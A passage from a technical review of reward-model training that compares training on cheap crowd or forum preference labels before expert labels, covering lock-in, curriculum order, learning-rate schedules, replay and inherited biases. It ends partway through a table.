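Researchers in the field of weak supervision have asked a similar question about labels from hand-written rules, such as a rule that files a bank customer's message under "lost card" if it contains certain words. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that many of the field's methods had an unacknowledged advantage because researchers tuned them on correct labels. Training directly on those correct labels usually gave a better model, and on most datasets about ten per category were enough to beat the specialised methods.

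Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, suspected that the datasets were too easy. They trained one model on correct labels only and another on rule-made labels followed by the same correct labels, then increased the number of correct labels until the first model matched the second. This is nearly the test for the third form of lock-in, except that the labels mark categories of text rather than preferences.

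On four of six older datasets, the model trained only on correct labels needed fewer than 200 of them to catch up with the model trained on cheap labels first. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31. On the remaining task, finding unfair clauses in websites' terms of service, it was still 5 points behind after training on all 200 available correct labels.

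When the two models perform equally well, the cheap labels may have started to hurt the staged model, or they may only have stopped helping it. Before that point, training on cheap labels first reduces the number of correct labels needed, and on the harder tasks the reduction was large. It isn't obvious whether the easier or the harder tasks are the better guide to reward models. A preference label has only two or three possible values, like the labels in the easier datasets, but the questions a reward model has to judge vary far more than messages to a bank.

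The rules also reflected some expertise, since a law graduate student wrote those for unfair clauses after studying 24 labelled examples. Such rules miss unusual wording but don't reproduce a layperson's false beliefs about the law, so we can't infer from Zhang, Cai and colleagues' results how well a second stage would correct those beliefs.

*Cheap Thrills* (2026) tests a similar sequence on neural networks that predict solutions to optimisation problems. The networks first learn to imitate rough solutions, then train on the problem's own objective, which needs no labels. A small number of rough solutions gave most of the benefit, while random solutions gave none. Fitting the rough solutions more closely did not consistently improve the final network. This matches the finding by Burns and colleagues that student models often do best when they stop training on weak labels early. These results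 suggest that developers should decide when to end the crowd stage by how well the model performs after the expert stage, not by how well it predicts crowd labels.

### Preference pretraining in 2021

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), one of Anthropic's first papers, introduced preference pretraining, using about 8 million pairs that no annotator had to label. StackExchange supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers with different scores, and Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments. The other 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia edits that undid suspected vandalism, with the restored text counted as the better version.

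The models trained on these pairs for one pass, then on much smaller datasets, including human comparisons of summaries and several sets of ethical judgments. With 500 pairs in this final stage, preference pretraining clearly improved the average accuracy of models above roughly a billion parameters but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The final datasets often had little in common with the forum and Wikipedia pairs, so the models had probably learned something fairly general from those pairs.

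The improvement depended on an extra term in the loss. During preference pretraining, the models minimised

loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the better text,

so they learned to predict the text of the better response as well as to score it above the worse one. With the preference loss alone, pretrained models did better than fresh ones when the final dataset was small, but fell behind as it grew. The language-modelling loss alone made little difference. Only the combination gave a consistent benefit.

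If cheap labels caused the third form of lock-in, we would expect a model to start ahead and then fall behind. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss alone taught "trivial" features, such as length or how often certain words appear, and that predicting the text forced the models to keep track of its meaning. They didn't test this directly. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was ten times lower in the final stage than in preference pretraining. With a higher rate, the models might have unlearned bad features sooner.

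If the explanation is right, a developer can apply the remedy without collecting more labels. In the weak-to-strong experiments, training on the text of responses also helped reward models. *GRAM* (2025) goes further and uses no preference labels in its first stage, in which the model learns to write two different responses to each prompt. The model then learns from human preferences in a later stage.

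### A first stage that is worse than none

Rankings learned from forums sometimes interfered with the next stage. Askell and colleagues reduced this problem by changing the form of the pairs. Suppose forum users prefer answer A to answer B. Instead of training the model to score A above B, they created two pairs:

- A with the tag "good" should beat A with the tag "bad".
- B with the tag "bad" should beat B with the tag "good".

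The model still learns that A is the better answer, but it never has to give A a higher score than B. The change raised accuracy after the final stage by an average of about 5 points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. Askell and colleagues propose that this is because a model trained on forum rankings has to unlearn part of them when the new annotators rank things differently. The tags may also reduce the model's bias towards length, because both sides of each pair contain the same text and the model can't lower its loss just by scoring long texts higher.

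To test the unlearning explanation, they built an artificial task from 676 two-letter symbols in an arbitrary order. They trained a model on a scrambled order in the first stage, then on the true order, using pairs of symbols, in the final stage. They made the scrambled orders by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. By a rough calculation, these orders still ranked about 98%, 93%, 77% and 55% of pairs correctly, respectively.

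The more scrambled the first order was, the more slowly the model learned the true one. Beyond some degree of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model that had skipped the first stage. Even the most scrambled order had more than half of the pairs correct, so training first on labels that are better than chance can still be worse than skipping that stage. The errors were systematic, because a misplaced symbol was in the same wrong place every time it appeared.

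This is the clearest demonstration of lock-in among these experiments, but its material is unusually simple. Nothing about a symbol indicates its true rank, so a model can't use prior knowledge or correct its ranking of one symbol by learning about another. By contrast, a language model that learns from a pharmacist about one potassium-based salt substitute may apply the lesson to others.

### Fifteen million forum pairs

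Wang and colleagues repeated preference pretraining on a larger scale in WorldPM, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They first compared forums by training the 7B model on 800,000 pairs from each. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, accuracy was 69.0% with the Quora pairs, 77.0% with Reddit and 84.4% with StackExchange. StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%. Removing the Quora pairs on which a strong reward model disagreed with the votes raised accuracy to 85.4%, but the same filter barely changed the result for StackExchange. Cheap labels therefore vary widely in quality, and a developer can measure this before buying any expert labels.

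The full first stage used 15 million StackExchange pairs. The second stage used HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000), or the RLHFlow collection (800,000). Wang and colleagues treat all three as human preference data, although UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model. For each dataset, they compared a model that had trained on forum votes first with one that had not.

With HelpSteer2 and the 7B model, the forum stage raised accuracy on OffsetBias from 78.9% to 86.6%. OffsetBias pairs a good response with one that looks good but is wrong or off topic, so it resembles the salt example more than most tests do. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 88.0% to 96.4%. Accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether responses follow precise instructions, fell from 58.8% to 57.3%. That drop is small enough that it could be chance, and the 72B model improved on IFEval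 by 4.4 points, so training on forum votes doesn't always lower IFEval accuracy.

The forum stage helped less when the second dataset was larger. Across all 18 accuracy scores that Wang and colleagues report for each setting, the average gain in percentage points and the number of scores that fell were as follows:

| Second-stage data | 7B: average gain | 7B: scores that fell | 72B: average gain | 72B: scores that fell |
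|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000) | 2.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000) | 1.2 | 4 | 1.4 | 5 |
| RLHFlow (800,000) | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 7 |

For the 72B model with 800,000 pairs, the average gain from the forum stage nearly disappears, and more than a third of the scores are lower with it, mostly by a small amount. The three datasets also differ in quality and subject, so size may not be the only reason for the trend.

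Right after the forum stage, the models scored around 90% on OffsetBias. After the 7B model had also trained on UltraFeedback, it scored 82.9%, barely above the 81.7% it reached with UltraFeedback alone. The second stage had removed most of what the forum stage had taught it about spotting attractive but wrong answers, a loss that lock-in would have prevented. A developer who adds an expert stage should check whether it has damaged anything useful from the crowd stage, as well as whether it has corrected the crowd's errors.

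Pretraining the reward model on forum data also improved the policy trained with it. Wang and colleagues trained two 72B reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one of them after forum pretraining, and used each for reinforcement learning. The policy trained with the forum-pretrained model scored 64.5 on the company's coding test and 78.1 on creative writing, compared with 56.6 and 73.5 for the other policy. Its mathematics score was only about 2 points higher.

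### How the preference for length faded

Early in forum training, the model correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which users preferred the longer reply, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Model scores also correlated more strongly with length than the votes did, and this gap shrank with more data and larger models.

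The model first learned the easy pattern that longer answers are better, as theory predicts, and then partly corrected it using the same source of cheap labels. StackExchange users often vote for short replies, so the data included many counterexamples to the pattern. If users had always chosen the longer answer, there would have been no counterexamples for the model to learn from.

The number of counterexamples matters too. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the data, each doubling of the number of pairs adds the same amount of accuracy. A developer can double the data many more times with millions of forum votes than with a few thousand expert labels. An expert set could still raise accuracy faster if it contained a much higher share of pairs whose better answer is shorter.

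Style also affects how the OffsetBias result should be read. The 78.9% and 86.6% are figures after what the researchers call style control. They combine the model's score with four measures of style:

adjusted gap = α × gap in scores + β · gap in style,

where the style measures are length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They fit α and the four weights in β to the labels of the test pairs, so the adjustment removes whatever style preference would lower the result on that test.

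Without the adjustment, the 7B model trained only on HelpSteer2 scored 63.8% on OffsetBias, and the one with a forum stage scored 82.4%. Changing only the weight given to style raised the HelpSteer2-only model by 15 points, so its scores contained much better information about which answers were wrong than its raw verdicts showed. This resembles the second form of lock-in, in which the model has the needed feature but its score gives that feature the wrong weight. Here, though, the model without a first stage on cheap labels had the larger problem. The unadjusted figures are the better guide for a developer, because a policy in training responds to the raw score.

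### Why the choice of test labels matters

Wang and colleagues compared three test sets, one labeled with votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), one with HelpSteer2 labels, and one with GPT-4's verdicts. Adjusting for style changed the results a lot on Arena votes and GPT-4 verdicts but very little on HelpSteer2. This effect grew with further training, as the forum-trained models relied less on style while the Arena voters' preferences stayed the same.

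The researchers call the HelpSteer2 labels expert annotations. The annotators were trained and had written guidelines, and several people labelled each item, but that doesn't make them experts on the subject of each question. The comparison therefore shows what careful labelling can do about style, but not what knowledge of medicine or law would add.

A reward model that is losing its preference for long answers can appear to be getting worse on a test set of crowd votes. In WorldPM, results on all three such test sets stopped improving early or declined, while the larger models kept improving on tests with a known right answer. A developer who judged the first stage by crowd votes might have stopped it millions of training pairs too soon.

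In one Arena example, the question was whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred a response that gave a false proof that it must. The other response gave a correct counterexample, because 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. WorldPM scored the correct response 0.76 and the false proof −1.84. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show how often the model was right and the voter wrong. But it does show that training on one kind of cheap label can correct errors in another.

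### Errors that a higher average can hide

Other reward models are trained in the same order. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's account of its language model, describes training a reward model on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on roughly 350,000 better ones. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) train a model to score generated music, first on 110,000 AI-labelled pairs and then on human judgments, including about 3,500 pairs from 31 annotators. They freeze the networks that turn sound and text into features, so training on the AI labels can't erase anything those networks represent. It can still make the layers above use the features badly, and training on the human judgments then has to correct this.

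A higher average accuracy doesn't show that the second stage has corrected every important error. Suppose that 2% of test pairs depend on a drug interaction. A reward model trained only on expert labels gets 70% of these pairs right, while a staged model gets 20% right because the crowd stage taught it to favour thorough-looking answers. If the staged model is 2.6 points better on everything else, its overall accuracy is still about 1.5 points higher. A developer who compared only the averages would choose the staged model, even though it is more likely to prefer an answer that recommends potassium to a patient on ramipril.

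WorldPM's safety results may include an error that survived the second stage of training. As forum training went on, the models became increasingly cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. After the second stage, the 72B model's safety scores were mixed. On one harmlessness test, it scored 0.5 and 1.1 points lower with the forum stage than without it for two of the three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the caution may be responsible, but the drops are small and nobody has traced them to particular questions.

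The WorldPM results are also weaker evidence about training on crowd labels before expert labels than they seem, because many StackExchange voters may be specialists. With HelpSteer2 as the second dataset, some of the 72B model's largest gains were in code and mathematics, where accuracy rose by 8.6 points on one coding test and 7.2 on one mathematics test. WorldPM may have trained on the more knowledgeable judges first in these subjects, so these gains don't show that a model can safely learn from laypeople before experts.

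## Curriculum experiments and published training recipes

WorldPM and the experiments by Mallen and Belrose always put the cheap labels first, so they can't isolate the effect of order. Other researchers have trained models on a fixed dataset in different orders, often sorting examples by difficulty but rarely by label quality.

### Difficulty and label quality

Curriculum learning means training on examples in a deliberate order, usually from easy to hard. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularised the idea in 2009, drawing an analogy with how people teach. In one of their experiments, a network learned to recognise regular shapes, such as squares and circles, before it saw rectangles and ellipses of all proportions. Some researchers now use the term for any planned order, such as from low-quality to high-quality data.

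Training on crowd labels and then expert labels moves from less reliable labels to more reliable ones. It probably also moves from easy questions to hard ones, because experts tend to get the questions that a crowd can't answer. In most preference datasets, though, the hard pairs have the least reliable labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, using OpenAI's summary comparisons, which record how confident the annotators were. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelling the same pairs made more mistakes where the annotators had been less confident. An easy-to-hard order on such data therefore moves from more reliable labels to less reliable ones, the reverse of crowd-then-expert.

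In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of difficulty, the complexity of a prompt and the closeness of its two answers in quality. The two measures had a correlation of only 0.12 on UltraFeedback. Neither identifies pairs that need an expert. The salt question, for example, is simple, and a pharmacist would see a large difference between its answers, but a layperson would prefer the worse one.

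### Thousands of orders for the same images

The largest test of training order comes from image classification. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 networks. They scored each image's difficulty by how consistently networks trained without that image predicted its label. They presented the images easiest first, hardest first, or in random order. A pacing function controlled how quickly the training set grew from a small part of the ordered data to all of it. They tried 180 pacing functions with each order, running each combination three times, on two standard sets of small photographs.

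With a normal training time of 35,200 steps, no order gave a statistically significant gain. Many schedules beat the average run of ordinary shuffled training, but this was because the researchers had tried so many schedules. For a fair comparison, they ran ordinary training 540 times, split the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group's average as the baseline. The schedules had no advantage over this baseline. A developer who tries a dozen orders for preference data and keeps the best should likewise compare it with the best of a dozen shuffled runs.

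Easy-first training did help when training was short. On the CIFAR-100 image dataset, it beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps, and by a wider margin at 352 steps, about one pass over the data. Reward models usually train for a single pass, so this result may be more relevant to them than the one for long training. At 352 steps, however, gradually enlarging the training set helped even when the images were in random order.

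Noisy labels produced the clearest gains. Wu and colleagues randomly scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels, and easy-first training won by a large margin each time. But at 20% and 60% noise, the best pacing functions simply never reached the mislabelled images. Those images had counted as hard because their labels contradicted similar images, so they were at the end of the queue. The gain came from leaving out bad labels, and a developer could get it by filtering. (At 40%, none of the 180 pacing functions stopped at the right point.)

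Filtering doesn't explain every gain. In a language-model pretraining experiment, *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) took the data that three ordered runs had used before their best checkpoint, shuffled it, and trained again. Training on this shuffled subset worked better than training on the full dataset in random order, but worse than the ordered runs. The comparison is somewhat biased toward ordering, because the researchers chose runs that had peaked early and then declined.

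*QuRating* (2024) trained a language model on the same 30 billion tokens of text in different orders. Sorting the text from least to most expertise required raised average benchmark performance by 0.6%, and the reverse order raised it by 0.5%, so the direction can't explain much of the benchmark gain. However, only the least-to-most order improved the model's predictions of unseen text.

### Leaving out the hardest preference pairs

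Much of the recent work on ordering preference data uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It defines a response's score as

score = β × ln(policy's probability of the response / original model's probability of it),

where β is a constant, and then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the scores. The policy therefore contains an implicit reward model, and the experiments are a reasonable, if imperfect, guide to explicit ones.

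Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on half of a preference dataset and used their loss on the other half to measure how difficult each pair was. They then trained four language models on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. The easy-to-hard runs did about as well as the runs on only easy pairs until they reached the hard pairs, and then got worse. The benefit therefore came mainly from excluding hard pairs rather than from the order.

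They tested three explanations for the harm. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs didn't help, which they took as evidence that wrong labels weren't the main cause. Mixing random examples into every batch to keep the model from forgetting the easy pairs made no difference, and neither did changing the learning rate. They concluded that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. As support, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the data, while a 14-billion-parameter model could use 81%.

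The flipping test is weak evidence about label errors, though. If 30% of the hardest labels are wrong, flipping all of them makes 70% wrong. Flipping them could help only if more than half were wrong.

If most of a dataset's labels come from crowd workers, excluding high-loss pairs would also remove many of the pharmacist's corrections, so developers should apply this filter only to the crowd labels.

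Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, kept the hard pairs but changed how the model learned from them. They sorted UltraFeedback by the rating gap between the two responses and used DPO on the easier pairs. In a final stage, they simply trained the model to write the preferred response from each of 7,387 hard pairs. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.8% to 36.7%, or from 9.4% to 14.4% after a correction for length. Its Arena-Hard score fell from 20.4% to 16.6%.

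The result also depended heavily on the cutoff for hard pairs. Treating about half of the pairs as hard lowered the length-corrected win rate to 3.8%, well below that of ordinary DPO. For a reward model, the closest equivalent is to add a language-modelling loss on the better response, which helped in Anthropic's early preference pretraining.

### One set of pairs, three orders

Lin and colleagues trained explicit reward models, which makes their experiment the most relevant to the question of order. They built four groups of pairs, each a quarter of the data:

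- A response to instructions to answer well, against a response to instructions to answer badly. These were the easiest pairs, and the instructions determined the label.
- An ordinary response against a deliberately bad one.
- A deliberately good response against an ordinary one.
- Two ordinary responses, with a label from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These were the hardest pairs.

They trained reward models on these groups in different orders, used each model to train a policy, and had GPT-4o compare the policy's responses with those of the base model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the policy won. The last row is for reward models trained on the same number of pairs, all of them ordinary.

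| Training data and order | Gemma 2B: harmless | Gemma 2B: helpful | Gemma 2B: summaries | Llama 8B: harmless | Llama 8B: helpful | Llama 8B: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 92 | 93 | 88 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Groups in random order | 85 | 85 | 82 | 86 | 87 | 85 |
| Hard to easy | 82 | 81 | 75 | 80 | 82 | 81 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 83 | 86 | 80 | 88 | 90 | 85 |

Order made a large difference here. Reward models trained from hard to easy did worse than those that never saw the additional kinds of pair. Each group stayed together in the random-order row, so the table doesn't show how well ordinary mixed training on the same pairs would work.

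This result may not count against crowd-then-expert training, because the groups differed in the kinds of response they contained as well as in label noise. The best order, easy-to-hard, ended with the noisiest labels, but those pairs were also the most like the ordinary responses the reward model would have to score during reinforcement learning. The worst order, hard-to-easy, moved from noisy labels to clean ones, but it ended with deliberately bad responses that the policy would rarely write.

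The result may therefore depend more on which responses are used in the last stage than on their difficulty or label quality. Researchers could test this by ending training on ordinary responses, with clean labels in one run and noisy labels in another. In the meantime, a developer who saves expert labels for the end should probably have the experts judge the policy's own responses rather than artificially bad ones.

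### Data that arrives when the learning rate is low

Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, because smaller updates reduce the noise in the final weights. Data used later therefore has less influence, which can mislead developers about whether a particular data order helps.

Suppose a reward model trains once on 9,000 crowd pairs and then 1,000 expert pairs, while the learning rate falls linearly to zero. The expert pairs are 10% of the data but receive only 1% of the learning rate summed over training, whereas the first 1,000 crowd pairs receive 19%. Under a cosine schedule, another common choice, the expert pairs receive about 0.16%. A developer might conclude that the crowd labels had caused lock-in, when the learning rate was too low for the model to learn much from the expert labels.

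Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, measured this effect in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared training on 30 billion tokens of web text sorted from low to high quality with training on shuffled text. With a constant learning rate, the sorted order gave a clearly lower loss on high-quality test data. When the rate fell to 1/300 of its peak, most of that advantage disappeared.

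They found two remedies. One is to lower the learning rate only to about a third of its peak. The other is to keep it constant and average the weights of the last few checkpoints, which reduces noise without shrinking the updates. The average benchmark scores were as follows:

| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Low to high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 |
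| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

The differences are small, but the better order depends on the learning-rate schedule. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal from more than 250 training runs. Its models had already trained on web text before a later training period that included a fixed amount of mathematics. Introducing the mathematics early and mixing it with web text worked better when the learning rate fell throughout this later period, while saving all the mathematics for the end worked better when the rate was constant.

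The best results came from keeping the learning rate high after mathematics data was added and lowering it only towards the end. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best decay lasted for the final 10% to 40% of training on mathematics.

*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to decide where in training to place high-quality data. After a run, researchers test the final model on every batch it saw and find those with the lowest loss, which the model has retained best. Placing high-quality data at the same point in a new run gave the best results. In a run whose learning rate dropped sharply, the best position was just before the drop rather than in the final low-rate phase.

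The same problem can affect experiments on preference order. If the learning rate falls during training, an easy-to-hard order can partly filter out the hard pairs, because they arrive when the updates are small. This might explain part of the gain that Pang and colleagues found from sorting. It could also make training on expert labels before crowd labels look safe, if the crowd labels arrived too late to change the model much.

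Staged training often avoids the problem by starting a new learning-rate schedule for the second stage. The developer still has to choose its peak rate, and a fair comparison of two orders requires tuning that rate separately for each order.

### Forgetting and replay

With a high learning rate in the final stage, the model may lose what it learned earlier, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. WorldPM's 7B model lost much of its ability to spot attractive but wrong answers this way when it trained on UltraFeedback after forum votes. An expert stage of mostly medical questions could similarly worsen a reward model's judgments of code or fiction.

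The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the earlier data into the later stage. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also improve performance on the new task. They trained small language models on web text and then on 4 million tokens of a target subject, with or without more web text mixed in. Without replay, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics or 1.09 times as much code to do as well as one with replay. Replay also raised a larger Llama model's accuracy on a web-navigation task by up to 4.5%.

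Replay helped most when the target subject was new to the model. It no longer helped when three quarters of the code data had already appeared in the first stage. A developer might therefore get part of the same benefit by including some expert labels in the crowd stage.

These gains may also depend on the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* fixed the total number of steps and the amount of mathematics data, so adding replay meant starting the mathematics earlier. Replay helped when the learning rate was falling, because the model saw more of the mathematics data while the rate was still high. With a constant rate, replay made the final result worse.

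Replaying crowd labels carries a risk that replaying web text during mathematics training does not, because a crowd label can directly contradict an expert's. Suppose pharmacists choose the short, correct answer 95% of the time and the crowd always chooses the long one. With the pharmacists' labels alone, the best-fitting score gap is 2.94 in favour of the short answer. If the crowd labelled a quarter of the final-stage pairs, on the same kind of question, the gap shrinks to 0.91. It would be safer to replay crowd labels only on subjects where experts have found them reliable.

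### Cohere's two-stage reward model

Published recipes show which orders developers use. The most detailed example for a reward model is in *Command A*, where Cohere gives the settings for both stages:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | About 4 million, "lower quality" | About 350,000, high quality |
| Source of labels | An ensemble of reward models | Strength of human preferences, ensembles of models, gold-standard labels |
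| Peak learning rate | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 16 |

Cohere got its cheap labels from models rather than a crowd. When a model's label in the second stage contradicted a human annotator's, Cohere moved the model's label to the first stage, so the most doubtful labels came early in training. For gold-standard pairs, Cohere set the reward model's target probability that the better response wins to 0.999, or to 0.5 for a tie.

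The learning rate is 13 times lower in the second stage, which looks like an attempt to protect what the model learned in the first. But the batch is 64 times smaller, so each pair makes up a much larger part of its update. A rough measure of one pair's influence is the learning rate divided by the batch size. At peak rates this is

(3 × 10⁻⁶ / 16) / (4 × 10⁻⁵ / 1,024) = 4.8,

so a second-stage pair has almost five times the influence of a first-stage pair. If the model sees every pair once, the second stage has 8% of the pairs and about 30% of the total influence. The estimate ignores how the learning rate changes within each stage and how the optimiser rescales gradients. Still, a developer who copied Cohere's low learning rate but kept the large batch would get a far weaker second stage.

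Cohere says it used two stages because reward models memorise their data, and performance collapsed when the models saw the same data twice. That is a reason not to repeat pairs, but it doesn't establish that the better labels should come last. The finished model scored 92.7% on RewardBench, and Cohere reports no result for a mixed or reversed order.

Cohere also trained its coding model in stages, first broadly on example answers, then on only high-quality examples, and finally with reinforcement learning. The second stage improved scores on the main coding benchmarks and caused "negligible regression" on tasks that had appeared only in the first. Forgetting is therefore avoidable, at least when the second stage doesn't contradict the first. Cohere averaged the weights of several training runs, which may have helped.

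### What other developers' recipes add

Most other published data orderings are for pretraining text. Luo and colleagues list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash among the language models trained first on general web text and later on mainly high-quality text. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained on consumer graphics cards, with data sorted from lowest to highest quality. To avoid wasting the best text, its developers resumed training from a late checkpoint at a constant learning rate and averaged six checkpoints from that run.

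The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares training with and without a larger share of curated text in the last 10%, under two learning-rate schedules. When the rate stayed constant until that point and then fell, adding curated text produced the best score of the four runs, 38.10. Under a cosine schedule, it produced a slightly lower score than keeping the data mix unchanged. The developers suspect that the model needed time to adapt to the new text and that the cosine schedule's learning rate was too low by then. If they had tested only the cosine schedule, they might have concluded that saving good data for the end doesn't help.

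Several developers use the same order, but this is weak evidence that it works best, because they read one another's reports and usually publish the recipe they used, not the alternatives they rejected. The order may also not carry over to reward models. High-quality text adds to what a model learned from the web more often than it contradicts it, whereas expert labels are mainly meant to overrule some of the crowd's labels.

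When a two-stage reward model succeeds, we can't tell from that result alone which difference between the stages mattered. Cohere's stages differ in the source of the labels, the number of pairs, the learning rate and the batch size, and probably in subject matter too. Two more training runs on the same pairs would help separate these effects. One would reverse the order of the stages, and the other would mix all the pairs and count each high-quality pair about five times. Each run would need its own tuned learning rate, and the test set should include many pairs on which the cheap and expert labels disagree.

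## Whether early training leaves biases that later data cannot remove

A reward model is usually built on a language model that has already picked up biases in pretraining, which no annotator chose. If those biases are hard to remove with preference data, the biases a reward model learns from crowd labels might also be hard to remove with expert labels.

### Leanings inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama language models and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared two groups of words from a psychological word list. Agency words, such as "success", concern individual goals, and communion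 words, such as "love", concern relationships. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did.

To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, using identical pairs and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed early, and stabilised about a third of the way through training. Each model went through the data twice, so the gap stopped narrowing after roughly 50,000 pairs, while the models were still training on new pairs. Repetition therefore can't explain the plateau, though a falling learning rate could explain part of it.

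Christian and colleagues compared runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs and found that more data helped. They concluded that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes about 100,000 pairs or more. In a further experiment, Qwen-based reward models still differed from both Llama- and Gemma-based ones after 100,000 pairs.

The gap was also large between two reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method included an extra term that preserves the language model's ability to generate text, and that term may have preserved the model's values too. A developer who adds a language-modelling term, as Anthropic did in preference pretraining, should therefore check which values it preserves along with useful knowledge.

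These results concern pretraining. A crowd's influence is probably easier to remove, because pretraining uses many orders of magnitude more data than any preference dataset, whereas a crowd stage might be only ten times the size of the expert stage. The preference pairs also provided little training signal to change the models' preferences, since few real comparisons depend on whether love is greater than freedom, and neither answer is wrong. By contrast, a pharmacist who rejects the potassium advice contradicts the crowd directly. Expert labels might therefore correct a crowd's error with far fewer than 100,000 pairs.

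The result applies to biases that the expert pairs don't cover. If 50,000 new preference pairs left part of an inherited bias in place, a few thousand expert labels on medicines are unlikely to remove the crowd's bias about a topic such as relationship advice.

The experiment is also a limited test of lock-in. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so full training might have closed the gap sooner. They also tested small models on one-word answers. Larger models may not be easier to correct, though, because the difference between the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma language models gave to "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size.

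Finetuning can also leave lasting values, and it is closer to the case of training on crowd labels and then expert judgments. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama-3 and Qwen-3 chat models through training on example answers and then on preference pairs. The example answers generally set the models' values, and the preference pairs rarely changed them. In a separate test with synthetic pairs that expressed chosen values, different preference-training algorithms produced different values from the same data, so how much of an early stage persists depends partly on the training method.

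### Counterexamples in the later data

Older experiments on image classifiers test persistence more cleanly, because the researchers planted the bias themselves. Two of them seem to contradict each other.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. They trained a network on the altered collection and then finetuned it on other datasets, none of which contained the square. When they put the square on test images, the finetuned network made more mistakes than one first trained without the square. Finetuning all the layers weakened this effect but didn't remove it.

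The same thing happened with natural images. In one first-stage dataset, dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After finetuning on photographs without people, the network was still more likely to predict "dog" when a person was in the picture. Biases from ordinary ImageNet training also persisted. A yellow circle, which ImageNet models associate with tennis balls, shifted the predictions of networks later finetuned on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball category. It did not have this effect on networks trained only on CIFAR-10.

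Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They trained a network to distinguish men from women in photographs of celebrities, which gave it strong gender features, and then finetuned it on 1,024 photographs to detect another attribute. For 7 of 11 attributes, the finetuned network was no more biased than networks first trained on a less gendered task. For the others, the difference shrank as the finetuning set grew. The starting network stopped mattering at around 512 photographs for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

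They also changed which photographs the finetuning set contained. In the original set, only 20% of the people with bags under their eyes were women, and a finetuned network's false positive rate was 0.46 lower for women than for men. Raising the share of women to 30% cut this gap to 0.27 with no loss of accuracy, and raising it to 40% cut the gap to 0.05 with a small loss. A moderate change to a small dataset can therefore remove most of the gap. Some of the original gap came from the unbalanced finetuning photographs, though, so these figures don't measure how much bias the network had inherited.

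Wang and Russakovsky think the two papers differ because Salman and colleagues froze most of the network during finetuning. That explains only part of it, since the yellow square still had an effect when all the layers were trained. The other difference is whether the later data contain counterexamples, meaning images in which the cue appears without the label it used to predict. Salman and colleagues tested this too, by adding the yellow square to finetuning images at random. Their results for the square were as follows:

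| Finetuning images | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
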